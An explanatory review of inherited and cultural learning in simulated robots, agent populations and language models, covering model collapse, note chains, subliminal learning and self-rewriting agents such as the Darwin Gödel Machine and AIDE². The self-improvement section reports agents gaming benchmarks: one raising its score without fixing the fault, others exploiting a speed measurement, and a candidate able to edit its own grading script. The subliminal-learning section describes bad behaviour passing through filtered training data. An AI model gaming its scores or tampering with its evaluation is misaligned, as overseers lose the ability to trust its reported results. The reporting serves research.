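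De Bruin and colleagues proposed that the earlier results differed because researchers had not considered whether the old and new conditions require conflicting behaviour, or whether a robot can tell which condition it is in. They tested this with simulated soft robots on a five-by-five grid. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, with 20 runs per set-up. Robots had 50 attempts to learn, using either reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose promising new settings.

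In the first test, the robots moved over rugged ground that changed by varying amounts between generations. Lamarckian inheritance did better no matter how much the ground changed, because a way of walking that works on one rough surface often works on another. In the second test, the ground was flat, but the robots had to move right in one generation and left in the next. A controller that was good in one direction was equally bad in the other, and Darwinian inheritance did better with both methods of learning.

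De Bruin and colleagues then added a sensor that indicated the required direction. Lamarckian inheritance became better again, while the sensor did not help the Darwinian robots. Lamarckian inheritance with reinforcement learning went from the worst of the four combinations to the best. The inherited controllers transferred poorly at first even with the sensor, but after a few generations the robots learned to use it, and one controller could work in both directions.

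Lamarckian inheritance therefore lost only when the changes were both conflicting and unpredictable. "Unpredictable" here means that the robot could not sense the change. The direction actually alternated on a regular schedule, so a child that inherited its grandparent's controller would always have had the right direction. The parent's controller always had the wrong one, which made the test the worst possible case for inheritance from parents. If the direction had changed at random, the parent's controller would have been right about half the time.

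### What to compare inherited learning with

An inherited change can help a newborn either because it contains the right behaviour or simply because it alters the newborn's behaviour in situations that matter. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* by comparing inherited learning with random changes of the same size.

Wu and colleagues simulated animals on a 32-by-32 grid. On each turn, an animal could rest, harvest food or divide. It kept a table of how valuable each action had proved in 128 situations, which differed in the animal's energy, the local food supply and whether it could divide. When an animal divided, its offspring could inherit changes that the parent had learned. No program picked the best animals to reproduce, so success depended on surviving and finding enough energy to divide. The researchers counted a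 population as established when it filled at least 95 per cent of the grid at five successive checks. They measured time in sweeps of 1,024 turns.

The best control kept the amount of change in each situation but randomised which actions the change favoured. For example, if a parent had learned to harvest when low on energy and near food, its offspring might have a stronger preference for resting in that situation. Each population could pass on 512 changes, all of the same overall size.

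With inherited learning, the population became established in all 20 runs, taking 2,290 sweeps on average. With this control, it became established in 18 of 20 runs, and the average was 7,160 sweeps. That average counts each of the two failures as 20,000 sweeps, but the 18 successes alone still averaged about 5,700.

Two weaker controls made the difference look much larger. When the program shuffled the changes across the whole table, only 2 of 20 populations became established, and when it made completely random changes, none did. About a quarter of the change in these controls, measured by its squared size, applied to situations that could never occur. A researcher using only these controls would conclude that populations almost always fail without inherited learning, whereas the better control shows mainly a difference in speed. Even the better control includes some inherited learning,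 because it preserves which situations the parent had learned about.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether inheritance helps by saving newborns from relearning. Once a population had passed on its 512 changes, they erased the action preferences of every newborn. Populations became established in only 6 runs, down from 20, and the average time rose from 2,480 to 18,280 sweeps. When they also made the newborns learn four times as strongly from each experience, all 20 populations became established, in 1,610 sweeps on average. With the same faster learning and no erasure, the average was 1,210. Inheriting preferences therefore helps animals much less when they can quickly relearn them.

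The ranking of learned and random changes could also reverse when the number of inherited changes was limited. In one set-up, newborns received 65 per cent of their parent's energy and could inherit everything it had learned. With no limit, learned changes established the population in 660 sweeps and random ones in 1,520. With a limit of 1,024 changes, learned changes established it in only 5 of 20 runs, while random ones did so in all 20.

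The probable reason is that the populations with inherited learning used up their allowance sooner. In a follow-up that restricted the size of changes, they did so in about 134 sweeps, compared with 724 for the random control. They reproduced faster, so they stopped passing on new learning when their members had less experience. When Wu and colleagues released the allowance gradually in another test, the learning populations filled an average of 76 per cent of the grid, up from 68 per cent, but none reached the 95 per cent threshold.

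The death rate also affected whether populations survived. When it was a quarter of the usual rate, every population became established without passing on any learning. Every population died out at five times the usual rate, even with inherited learning.

### Writing errors back into DNA

In *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, Shiju, Arras and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about Lamarckian inheritance. They stored the melody of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" as DNA, with the DNA as the genes and the music as the body. Each combination of a note and its length had four possible DNA sequences. Software could turn the DNA into music and altered music back into DNA, whereas cells cannot turn proteins back into DNA.

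In computer simulations lasting 20 generations, Shiju's team introduced one error per generation into the DNA, the music or both. With errors in both, the melody went through 40 changes instead of 20. The team concluded that one-way inheritance is better because it gives errors fewer opportunities to arise. They argued that if early life had used two-way inheritance, frequent mutation could have driven it to extinction.

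They also ran four rounds with synthetic DNA, playing the tune through loudspeakers and recording it in a noisy room. In each round, twelve volunteers voted for their favourite of five versions. The volunteers consistently chose the least altered version, so selection could still remove some of the damage.

The doubling follows from the design, which allowed one error at each of two steps. The larger limitation is that nothing in the system learned. The music changed because of inserted errors or background noise, whereas the robots changed their controllers to improve their performance. In the Price equation, noise that makes the tune worse gives a negative transmission term, while useful learning gives a positive one. The experiment therefore shows that an extra, unreliable copying step adds errors, but it doesn't test whether the benefits of inheriting useful learning outweigh the harm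 from those errors. It also used only one tune, and the company that made the DNA supplied only error-free data, so the researchers could not measure synthesis errors.

### Applying the results to large models

None of these experiments used a large language model. The soft robots' controllers had 321 adjustable numbers and the grid animals' tables had 384, compared with the trillion that Hinton mentions for a large network. Developers therefore can't use figures such as the 25 per cent gain in *Lamarck's Revenge* to predict how much a language model would gain. The simulations are more useful for identifying conditions to test in larger systems.

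Similarity between parent and child probably matters for AI models too. Weights copied into a network of the same design are like a child with exactly its parent's body, so everything the parent learned still fits. Notes passed between different models, as in *MemCollab*, are more like controllers passed between different bodies. One precaution would be to test inherited notes on the new model before relying on them, just as the robots retested their parent's best controllers.

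The direction sensor also has a parallel in the task description that a language model reads, which lets one set of weights support behaviours that would otherwise conflict, such as writing formally for one user and casually for another. Inherited learning is more likely to cause harm when nothing in the description shows that conditions have changed. For example, a bank's agent might keep following a saved note after the bank has changed the rule behind it, if nobody has updated the documents the agent can search.

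Baldwinian search is harder to transfer because it requires so much training. To use it on the weights themselves, a developer would have to train many networks, choose the starting points that led to the best results, and discard the training. This is practical for a robot that learns in 50 attempts but not for a model that takes months to train. Developers who keep building on the same weights therefore need other ways to avoid dead ends, such as keeping several separately trained models.

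Wu and colleagues' controls would be easier to copy. A stricter version of Tablan and colleagues' test of saved notes would add a second agent whose notes matched the first agent's in length and situations covered but recommended random actions. If that agent also improved, some of the original gain would have come from drawing attention to the right situations rather than from what the first agent had learned to do in them.

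## Whether knowledge grows or decays when models learn from models

In the simulations of robots and grid animals, every newborn could test what it had inherited against its own surroundings. A language model that trains on another model's text, or an agent that reads another agent's notes, often has no way to test what it copies. Copying can then spread knowledge quickly, but it can also spread mistakes that nobody notices. Anthropologists modelled both outcomes in human populations long before language models existed.

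### Rogers's paradox

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying need not raise a population's average success, however easy it is. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduces the result with 1,000 simulated agents. Only one behaviour is right at any time, and it has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. An agent that tries to work out the right behaviour alone succeeds 62.7 per cent of the time. It can instead copy a random agent without penalty, which works if that agent's behaviour is still right. Agents with the right behaviour are more likely to survive, and new agents adopt the survivors' way of learning.

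Copying spreads at first because survivors usually have the right behaviour. But copiers discover nothing, so as they multiply, fewer agents notice changes and more copiers pick up outdated behaviour. Copying stops spreading when it works no better than learning alone. Everyone then does as well as an independent learner, whose success never depended on the number of copiers, so the population is no better off than before copying began. On Collins and colleagues' measure, the population ends at 0.58, the independent learner's success rate multiplied by a 93 per cent chance of survival.

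They then added an AI system that learned the average behaviour of the whole population at every step and that anyone could copy without penalty. The result was still 0.58. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports almost the same figure, 0.578, with several AI systems. That figure rose greatly when a coordinator chose whom each agent learned from.

Making the AI unavailable whenever agents would do better alone reduced their reliance on it but left the average unchanged. Checking its answers did raise the average. If copying works 60 per cent of the time, an agent that recognises the failures and tries to work out the behaviour itself succeeds in 85 per cent of cases (1 − 0.4 × 0.373). The AI could also raise the average by making its own discoveries, if these took little effort and were usually right. When they were often wrong, populations that didn't check them could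 end up worse off.

In another version, each use of the AI reduced an agent's ability to learn alone by a tenth, so ten uses would leave the agent with 35 per cent of that ability. This loss made populations that checked the AI's answers do worse, unless their members could also learn from one another.

The paradox arises partly because a behaviour in the model is either right or wrong, so nobody can improve what they copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that copying raises average success if it makes people's own learning easier or more accurate, as a textbook does for a physicist.

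### Population size and lost skills

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich modelled skills that people can improve but usually copy badly. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Henrich argued that the island had too few people to maintain its most complex skills.

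In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled of *N* people. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures how much. A few learners surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of *N* people is ahead of the average by β ln *N*, and the average copy falls short of the best by α − βε. The equation is the difference between the two.

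Skill grows if the population *N* is greater than a critical size, e^(α/β − ε). If α is seven times β, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616 people. A group of 100 would lose 1.8β of skill per generation, while 4,000 people, a common estimate for Tasmania when Europeans arrived, would gain 1.9β. The Tasmanians would lose a skill only if it were harder to copy. If α were nine times β, for example, the critical population would be about 4,550. Since the ratio is hard to measure, the model can explain a loss in a population of almost any size.

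Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that archaeological and ethnographic records don't consistently link larger populations with more complex tools. They also questioned the assumption that learners can find and copy the best person, because people in small societies learn many skills from their parents. If everyone copies a parent instead, the ln *N* term disappears, and the average skill changes by −α + βε regardless of population size. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014), which simulated populations of 100, 225 and 400 with a different model, also found that size made no qualitative difference.

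When the equation is applied to AI, *N* copies of one model may not count as *N* learners. The benefit of numbers comes from choosing the best of many independent attempts, and identical models tend to make similar ones. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They attribute this to the number of independent lines of reasoning. If each line removes 30 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, two agents that reason differently leave 49 per cent of the original uncertainty, while 16 that reason alike leave 70 per cent. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) adds that outputs are more closely correlated within a family of models than between families.

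If 10,000 agents amounted to only 100 independent learners, the skill in the first example would shrink by 1.8β per generation instead of growing by 2.8β. This is only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues tested agents on questions and did not follow them over generations. Henrich's threshold also does not apply to copied weights, because copying a file loses nothing and a single model is enough to preserve a skill. The number of learners matters when knowledge passes through notes or training data, where some of it can be lost.

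### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how training data can lose knowledge over generations. A developer trains a model on human text, has it write new text, trains a second model on that text alone, and repeats the process. Suppose one in 1,000 of the human documents mentions a rare disease, and the first model writes 1,000 documents, each with the same chance of mentioning it. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does, in which case no later model can learn about the disease from its training data.

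As rare topics disappear, common ones take their place. At first the models may still do well on ordinary questions, which makes the loss easy to miss, but eventually their output has little variety and little connection with the original text. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* mentions a test that started with text about medieval architecture. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits.

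The process resembles genetic drift, in which small populations lose gene variants by chance. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a language model trained in a loop on model output, with no new data, ends up producing a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, as it does for a neutral gene variant. Measurements also lose their spread. If each model uses the standard method to fit a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous model, the average variance falls by 1 per cent per generation, to 37 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations and below 1 per cent after 500.

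Besides chance omissions, errors can arise because a model is too simple to represent its data exactly or because training fails to find the best weights. Developers can worsen the loss of knowledge by setting a model to choose only its most likely words, because this removes rare material from the next training set.

Developers normally keep their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared training each new model on only the newest data with training it on all the data so far. In a simple regression model, the squared error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced old, but stayed below about 1.64 times the first model's error when the data accumulated. The batch added in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so it adds 1/*i*² times the first model's error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. The team found the same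 pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

Accumulating data limits the error but doesn't remove it on its own. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out when the error disappears for batches that mix real and generated data the developer can't tell apart. Each round, their model adds a new batch and fits a bell curve to all the data so far. They multiply the share of the new batch that is real by the batch's share of the whole collection. The estimate converges on the truth exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite.

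Any constant share of real data, however small, is enough to lead to the truth. The share can also fall towards zero if it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, a share that falls as 1/log *t* in round *t* is enough, but one that falls as 1/√*t* isn't.

However, convergence can be very slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. When 90 per cent is generated, the squared error of the estimate falls roughly as *t*^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many with real data alone. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see value in detecting generated data.

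Xie and Hu are more pessimistic, reporting that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about old data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers retrained a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, on a new mixture of real and generated data each round. It stayed stable when 90 per cent of the mixture was real but drifted steadily when only 10 per cent was. Turgeman and Tirer's guarantee for small shares of real data assumes that the developer also keeps all the data from earlier rounds. A developer who keeps the original text can also reverse collapse by training a new model on it.

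Models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web, so complete collapse is unlikely if developers keep old data and add some new data. Losing rare knowledge is a more realistic danger, because average scores can rise while a model gets worse on subjects few people ask about.

### Chains of agents and their notes

Knowledge can also be lost without any training, when agents pass on what they know as text. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this in 1932 by having people retell stories in a chain, as in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) applied the method to language models. As the texts passed along the chain, they drifted towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. These levels are attractors in Sperber's sense, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

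A story has no correct answer, so drift in a story doesn't show how much knowledge a chain loses. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives in a world and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A designer could state all the rules within that limit, and agents given the designer's note nearly always succeeded. The starting position changed with every life, so a successor could use a general rule but not a memorised route.

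All six models learned less in a chain than as a single agent. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience, and its eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives. But the chains were still improving at the end, so knowledge was growing more slowly rather than decaying.

Liu then varied what the note-writers could read and what the next agent received. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

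| What each life started with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Summarising the record once lowered the score by about 0.8 points, and repeatedly summarising the summaries lowered it by another 1.8. Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, hardly helped. Raising the note's length limit to 1,500 characters brought the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

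The contents of the notes support this explanation. Across all the worlds, when GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, it was also correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives, and no writer in the ordinary chain had seen more than one life. In worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

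Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish had reached a similar conclusion about human learners in 2007. In their mathematical model, a chain of people who each see only the previous person's output drifts towards what the learners already expected and away from the evidence. Keeping the original evidence and returning to it is therefore the remedy for notes, much as it is for model collapse. This requires storage, but the agents doing the work can still start from a short note.

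### Populations that improve on what they inherit

Knowledge can accumulate only if agents can learn from one another. In 2023, Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in simulated 3D worlds where they had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agents learned to follow a demonstrator and to repeat its route after it had left, even in worlds new to them. They could also learn from a human-controlled demonstrator. The agents copied the route accurately within a single generation but did not improve on it.

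Jonathan Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents improve over generations. Their agents could observe a member of the previous generation and explore on their own, in tasks such as memorising sequences and finding short routes between cities. After several generations, these agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in one lifetime. Success depended on balancing copying with independent learning, as Rogers's paradox would suggest.

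The chain did better than the single learner in this experiment but worse in Liu's. Cook's agents could watch their predecessors act, so they didn't depend on a short summary. A new learner may also avoid an old one's habits. Liu found a hint of this with GPT-6 Astra, whose new agents did slightly better with the full record than the agent whose experience it recorded.

Knowledge can grow even if the best performers don't do the teaching. Yasser Bourahla, Manuel Atencia and Jérôme Euzenat (2022) simulated agents that adjusted their knowledge when they disagreed with one another. Earlier experiments had allowed only the most successful agents to teach the next generation, or had started some agents with correct knowledge. Bourahla and colleagues removed both conditions, and knowledge still improved across generations, as long as agents of the same generation interacted for long enough. In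 Henrich's model, by contrast, learners have to find the best teacher because they have no other way to correct a bad copy.

Correction also determined whether models improved or got worse in Zhuang (2025), *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*. Four small language models of different kinds solved reasoning problems, and a solution entered their shared memory only if all the other models judged it correct. The models then trained on the stored solutions. Over many rounds, their average score on four tests rose from 41.5 to 54.8 per cent. Without the peer checks, it fell to 37.8 per cent. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of similar models, probably because their members were less likely to make the same mistakes.

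A growing shared culture doesn't always help the population that carries it. In *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Marriott and Chebib (2016) simulated foragers that had to gather food, find mates and breed. Foragers that could exchange daily routines developed more efficient ones than foragers that couldn't. But the foragers that could exchange routines went through generations at about half the rate, and some of their populations collapsed.

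Results for populations of language models also depend on which model the agents use. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents decided how much to donate to one another. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection may not explain all of these changes, because a model may tend to make its strategies more or less generous whenever it rewrites them.

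In *SwarmWorld* (2026), Pal, Wang and Buehler studied technology instead of cooperation. Hundreds of initially identical agents built devices and wrote programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested the devices in a simulator under new disturbances. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), agents mostly learned about existing technology by observing it, and they could run an inherited program without reconstructing it from a description. The societies produced a broader and more resilient range of technology than agents that worked alone, but picking the best of many isolated attempts remained a competitive way to get the single best device.

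The agents also became less alike, dividing into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Copies of one model may therefore count as more than one learner if their surroundings give them different experiences and work.

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), three agents kept no memory between turns except a shared text store that constantly decayed. They learned to maintain the store, divided up roles and wrote increasingly complex myths. This is good evidence that a culture can outlast its members' memories, but weaker evidence that knowledge grows, since a myth can become more elaborate without becoming more accurate.

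### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on traits that nobody can find in its output, which Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than it had before the training.

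The transfer depends mainly on teacher and student starting from the same base model. A small change in the weights that makes a model favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers by making a similar change, and so acquire the same preference. A differently trained model would need a different change to match them. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. They also found that a teacher trained to behave badly could pass on some of that behaviour through filtered numbers, so removing suspicious content from training data doesn't fully prevent the transfer.

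The effect proved fragile in later tests. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a method of further training that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The effect was usually strongest when this set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Qwen model that had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves under Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in no more than about 13 per cent when tested with none. When the instructions in both training and testing told the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 98 per cent, up from 9 per cent before training. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

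The title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could test only open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains its models. Cloud's team had also produced a similar effect without LoRA, in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. And because LoRA takes little compute and is popular, an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still reach many models.

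Researchers don't yet know whether such a trait would survive several rounds of distillation, which Xie and Hu list as an open question. Meanwhile, a developer can choose a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. If that isn't practical, the developer can test the student for the teacher's known traits, using the same opening instructions as in training, since a test with different instructions could miss those traits.

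## AI agents that rewrite themselves

Copying what a model has learned produces nothing new unless something changes the copy. In several recent systems, an AI agent makes these changes by editing program code or written instructions, and the system keeps the edits that score well. How far these systems direct their own evolution depends on what varies, what the next version inherits, what evaluates the variants and who sets the goal.

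### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so only the code around the model could change.

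Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many children lowers it, but the chance is never zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, and the edited code becomes a new agent, the child.
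4. The system tests the child, starting with ten tasks and adding more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent, for example, could view or replace only whole files. Later agents could view chosen lines and replace a single piece of text, or make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one.

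After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The Polyglot gain had looked larger during the run, when the best agent scored 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks. The highest of many noisy scores is often partly luck, and nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set.

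The parent learns from its failures and writes the lesson into code that its child inherits, so the process is Lamarckian in the sense that matters for program code. It is also Darwinian, because agents with higher scores tend to leave more children. Zhang and colleagues tested the archive's contribution by running a version without one, in which each new agent descended from the latest working agent. One bad edit then held back all later agents, and the full system performed better. Two ancestors of the full system's best agent had scored lower than their own parents. In Benito and colleagues' mathematical problem, Lamarckian search got stuck because every generation inherited the same dead end. An archive can help a search escape by letting it return to earlier variants.

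In another comparison, the first agent did all the editing, while its improved descendants only solved tasks. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that as agents got better at programming, they also got better at improving agents.

The inherited code also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run, solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 per cent with the evolved code. OpenAI's o3-mini improved only from 23 to 33 per cent. As with saved notes, how much the inherited code helped depended on the model using it.

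People chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. Other systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of both an agent's own score and its descendants' performance, so a mediocre agent with strong descendants can be a favoured parent. These systems still need a good test, since at least one self-modifying agent has raised its score without fixing the fault being measured.

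### AlphaEvolve and AIDE²

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, edits programs that solve a particular problem but does not edit its own code. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with a language model introducing variation and the evaluator measuring fitness. But the variation is not blind, because the model can read a program and reason about what to change.

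*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that after each round, only the highest-ranked correct programs return to the database the model draws from. The system can preserve variety by keeping several populations partly separate, or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity instead of only the best overall.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, because many details of what they wanted became clear only once they saw results. The experts were therefore changing the definition of success while AlphaEvolve's programs were adapting to it.

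AlphaEvolve has also contributed indirectly to its own successors. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up code used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar search to a research agent's own code. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so none can score higher by spending more. A new version replaces the current one only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

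Over eight days, the outer agent in the main run proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed this test. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and gave the language model the full history of the search. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and gave the model a short summary instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, this made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter.

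The agent also inherited a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over later runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule may have survived because it arrived with useful changes, like the irrelevant traits that spread in Soubki and colleagues' training experiments.

Selection for high grades could have made the agent better at cheating. The researchers tested this with 38 cases in which an agent could make a piece of code look faster in isolation without an equal gain in real use. The original agent exploited the measurement in 21 cases, the final agent in 12, and the engineers' agent in 15. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference of three cases between the final agent and the engineers' agent could easily be chance.

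One of the edits repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case in a task whenever one case failed. The researchers point out that AIDE² fixed the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But this also shows that a candidate could alter part of the process that graded it, and a less benign edit could have abused that access.

Although the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run. The researchers then had one of the evolved agents do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, and the engineers' agent do it in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and results varied too much to show which agent was better at making improvements. This doesn't contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because the fixed editor there was a deliberately simple first agent, whereas here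 it was a mature product. Neither experiment shows that each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

### Evolving written instructions

A language model's written instructions, or prompt, are easier to change than its code and affect its behaviour immediately. *Promptbreeder* (2023), by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, evolved prompts for tasks such as school mathematics. It repeatedly picks two prompts at random, scores both on a sample of questions and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A language model makes the changes by following a second prompt, which can also evolve.

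Fernando and colleagues called one type of alteration Lamarckian. The program takes a worked solution that reached the right answer and asks the model what instruction might have produced it. If a model told only to "solve the problem" happens to list every quantity before calculating, the reconstructed instruction might be to list the quantities first. Later attempts would then be told to do what the earlier one did by chance.

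This is closer to the strict meaning of "Lamarckian" than most uses of the word, because information passes from the product back to the instructions. Weismann knew of no mechanism that could do this in animals, and Hodgson and Knudsen doubted that anything could do it readily. Promptbreeder guesses which instructions led to a solution. Many different instructions could have done so, so the program still has to test its guess against other candidates.

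In GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model reads a record of what a system did on a few tasks, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and revises the prompt. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular tasks, even if their average score is lower, so that later prompts can build on them.

Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA could outperform reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer attempts. This is probably because reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to a score, while a written record can contain much more. For instance, a program that fails a test might score zero, but its error message may identify the faulty line.

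### Who decides how widely to search

| System | What varies | What passes on | What scores the variants | The goal people set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own code | The parent's edited code | Coding benchmarks | Solve more programming tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for one problem | High-scoring programs | An evaluator, usually the user's | Find a better solution |
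| AIDE² | A research agent's code | The best version so far | Results on hidden data | Get better results for the same budget |
| Promptbreeder | Prompts, and prompts for altering them | Altered or reconstructed prompts | Accuracy on sample questions | Answer more questions correctly |
| GEPA | Prompts | Revised prompts | Results on chosen tasks | Perform those tasks better |

Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and AIDE² as signs that AI systems may come to direct their own evolution. In all three, a language model proposes changes for a reason, and scores determine which changes last. In Lo and Zhao's model, the agent also decides how widely to search, whereas people fixed the number of cycles in the Darwin Gödel Machine and both the number of rewrites and the budget for each task in AIDE². A version of AIDE² could change how it divided its budget between new ideas and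 refinements, but could not increase the budget.

These systems are therefore only partly agent-directed. By Boudry and Friederich's standard they are also domesticated, since people control which variants reproduce, at least through the rules they set. That control depends on the scores measuring the behaviour people want. If they don't, a faster search only produces unwanted behaviour sooner.

### The Navier–Stokes run

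In September 2026, OpenAI used a large group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can become infinite in a finite time. The agents built up a shared stock of findings, which makes the run an example of cultural transmission within a single project. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, they did not improve by editing their own code.

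OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff set groups of agents to work on several famous open problems on 1 September. Agents could exchange messages within their group, and different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down.

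Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and prompted others with them. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

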